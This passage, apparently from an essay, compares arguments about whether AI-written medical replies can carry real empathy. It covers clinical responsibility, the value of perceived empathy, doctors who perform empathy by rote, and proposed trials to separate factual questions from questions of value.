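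Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Perry has since worked on Rubin and colleagues' experiments with author labels. Participants preferred a human author most strongly when replies expressed shared feeling and care, which fits Perry's first reason somewhat better than the second. Researchers could test the role of effort directly by showing patients identical messages and telling some that the doctor spent ten minutes writing and others that the doctor picked the text from a menu.

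### Memory, responsibility and the power to act

Another argument starts from the premise that a clinical relationship requires memory, responsibility and the power to act, as well as empathy. It does not depend on a theory of what machines can feel.

Software can remember a patient, unless it starts each conversation afresh, and a clinic could let it book a test or call back a patient who missed an appointment. Giving it responsibility for the patient is harder. *Why care resists coding* (2026) argues that care depends on mutual vulnerability and on a role in which the carer is answerable to the patient, and that AI systems as currently designed and deployed have neither. Members of the public raise similar doubts. One person quoted in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* wondered whether a robot "would know how to take responsibility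 for this person".

*Why care resists coding* directs this objection mainly at AI that replaces clinicians in dealing with patients, and less at AI that filters or structures the contact between them. It accepts AI that supports a clinician who remains answerable, which could include an AI draft that a doctor checks and signs. AMIE's chats in the Boston clinic are harder to classify, because AMIE dealt with patients directly while clinicians supervised and made the decisions.

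The argument also applies to many humans. A volunteer on Reddit has no record of the patient, no duty to follow up and no way to order a test. Neither the volunteer's reply nor ChatGPT's can show a clinical relationship, so the gap between their empathy scores can't measure one. But suppose a patient's own doctor writes, "Scan is clear. I've moved your blood test to March and will call you after it." This message shows that the doctor remembers the patient, has already acted and has promised to do more, yet an outside rater might give it 2 out of 5 for empathy.

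Written words can be evidence of a relationship, but a rater needs to know what came before and after them. Researchers could give raters a year of messages between a patient and a clinic, then check the medical record for whether any promised calls took place. An AI system that did well on that test would have shown much more than a kind tone, though a person or an organization would still have to be responsible for its mistakes.

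### The case for perceived empathy

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI's expressions of empathy leave people feeling understood and cared for, and sets aside whether AI can really empathize. It argues that making people feel this way could improve human welfare. In terms of the five steps, this argument goes directly from the reply to the benefit, skipping the steps between.

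They argue that, unlike people, AI doesn't get tired of empathizing, avoid doing it for strangers or favour its own group. ChatGPT did none of these things in their own trials, but a few informal conversations are weak evidence for a claim about bias. They cite stronger evidence about disclosure. In experiments, people were more willing to disclose personal information to a virtual agent because they worried less about its judgement, and they felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. Disclosure was also the first benefit that Montemayor and colleagues credited to human empathy.

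Inzlicht and colleagues also insist that users must know when empathy comes from an AI. This weakens the support they can draw from the Reddit study they cite, because the clinicians who rated the replies didn't know who had written them. They acknowledge that those clinicians were onlookers and call for research that asks the recipients. They accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has chosen to make an effort for them, which is close to Perry's view. In *The Anti-Anti Approach*, Inzlicht (2024) later described the article as less about promoting AI than about defending it from critiques he considered misguided.

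Trials of empathic care give the shortcut some indirect support. The clinicians in them learned what to say and do, so the small health benefits may not depend on what the clinicians felt. But feeling cared for can also harm a patient. Someone who feels so well understood by a chatbot that they put off seeing a doctor may have a cancer that an unfriendly surgeon would have found. Inzlicht and colleagues note that unconditional empathy may also validate harmful behaviour.

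Later critics consider effects beyond the individual user. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* (2025) predicts that people will stop seeking empathy from one another and stop giving it, because a chatbot is always available while asking a person is often an imposition. It adds that people often respond with unwelcome advice instead of pure sympathy. In medicine, though, a patient may need unwelcome advice, such as to stop drinking.

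In their forthcoming chapter *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It* (in a book edited by Perry and Cameron), Landes and Everett call AI empathy fake and worry that selling it turns a human virtue into a commodity. They suggest using AI to train people instead, for instance by having it play a patient in a written role-play. They note that text leaves out facial expressions and tone of voice but still consider it an effective medium for empathy. Their objection is to the writer, so it would stand even if AI passed every test of written empathy.

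### Doctors who perform empathy

Many patients don't have the kind of doctor critics often compare AI with, one who has time to listen and feels for the patient. Doctors write "I'm sorry to hear that" many times a week, as their training encouraged, and can't feel sorrow each time. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) found that 29 of 101 articles discussed empathy or the lack of humanness in AI. According to one of these articles, not all professionals are good at sensing what is wrong with a patient, and AI could make care less dependent on which professional the patient sees.

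Lack of time widens the gap, as in the rushed forum replies that Ruben and colleagues analysed. If a patient's realistic alternative to an AI's reply is two hurried lines or a week's wait, the AI may be the better option even if Montemayor and colleagues are entirely right about its inner workings.

A doctor who performs empathy still differs from a machine that does. Montemayor and colleagues observe that people can't simply decide to resonate with someone, but they can decide to pay attention, and often begin to resonate once they do. A doctor who starts with a stock phrase may therefore come to feel concern. Even a doctor who feels nothing is responsible for the patient's care.

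It is unclear whether patients can tell if a doctor really feels empathy. The Brazilian doctors' ratings of their own empathy hardly matched their patients' CARE scores, but the doctors' questionnaire emphasized understanding over emotion, so the mismatch can't show whether patients detect real feeling. Researchers could ask doctors right after each consultation how moved they were and compare each answer with that patient's rating.

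### Questions of fact and questions of value

Each of these positions combines a claim that research could test with a judgement about what matters.

| Argument | What a study could find out | What depends on values | Does it count against a doctor who writes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy needs real-time attunement | Whether patients disclose less to a chatbot than to an attentive doctor | Whether comfort justifies deceiving a confused patient | Yes, in delayed messages |
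| Empathy is a costly choice | Whether patients read warmth as a sign of effort | Whether care has to cost the carer something | Yes, if the doctor uses a template or an AI draft |
| A relationship needs someone answerable | Who notices and acts when a patient gets worse | Whether that must be a person | Yes for a stranger, no for the patient's own doctor |
| Perceived empathy is enough | Whether patients who know it is AI are better off months later | Whether feeling cared for has value when nobody cares | No, it also defends a doctor who feels nothing |
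| AI will erode human kindness | Whether regular users seek and give less empathy over time | How much relief now is worth that loss | Hardly |

One trial could answer several of the factual questions. Patients with a long-term illness would receive messages for a year from their own doctor, from another doctor, or from an AI with a named clinician responsible for it, and would always know which. The researchers would measure what patients disclosed, whether they followed treatment, how quickly someone acted on a warning sign, and how the patients' health changed. Without the group receiving messages from another doctor, the researchers couldn't tell whether patients missed a human author or just someone who knew them.

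If the patients with the AI did as well as the others, Inzlicht and colleagues could count that as a success. Montemayor and colleagues would have to give up the prediction that patients who know about the AI benefit less, but they could still object to calling its messages empathy. Landes and Everett could still object to buying comfort from a technology company.

Patients may also disagree with one another about these values. In *Cautious optimism*, a 2025 study of public views on medical AI, one participant wanted to protect vulnerable patients from being misled by bots that simulate empathy, but saw practical benefits when no staff or family were available. Another said there were things they would not tell a human doctor for fear of being judged.
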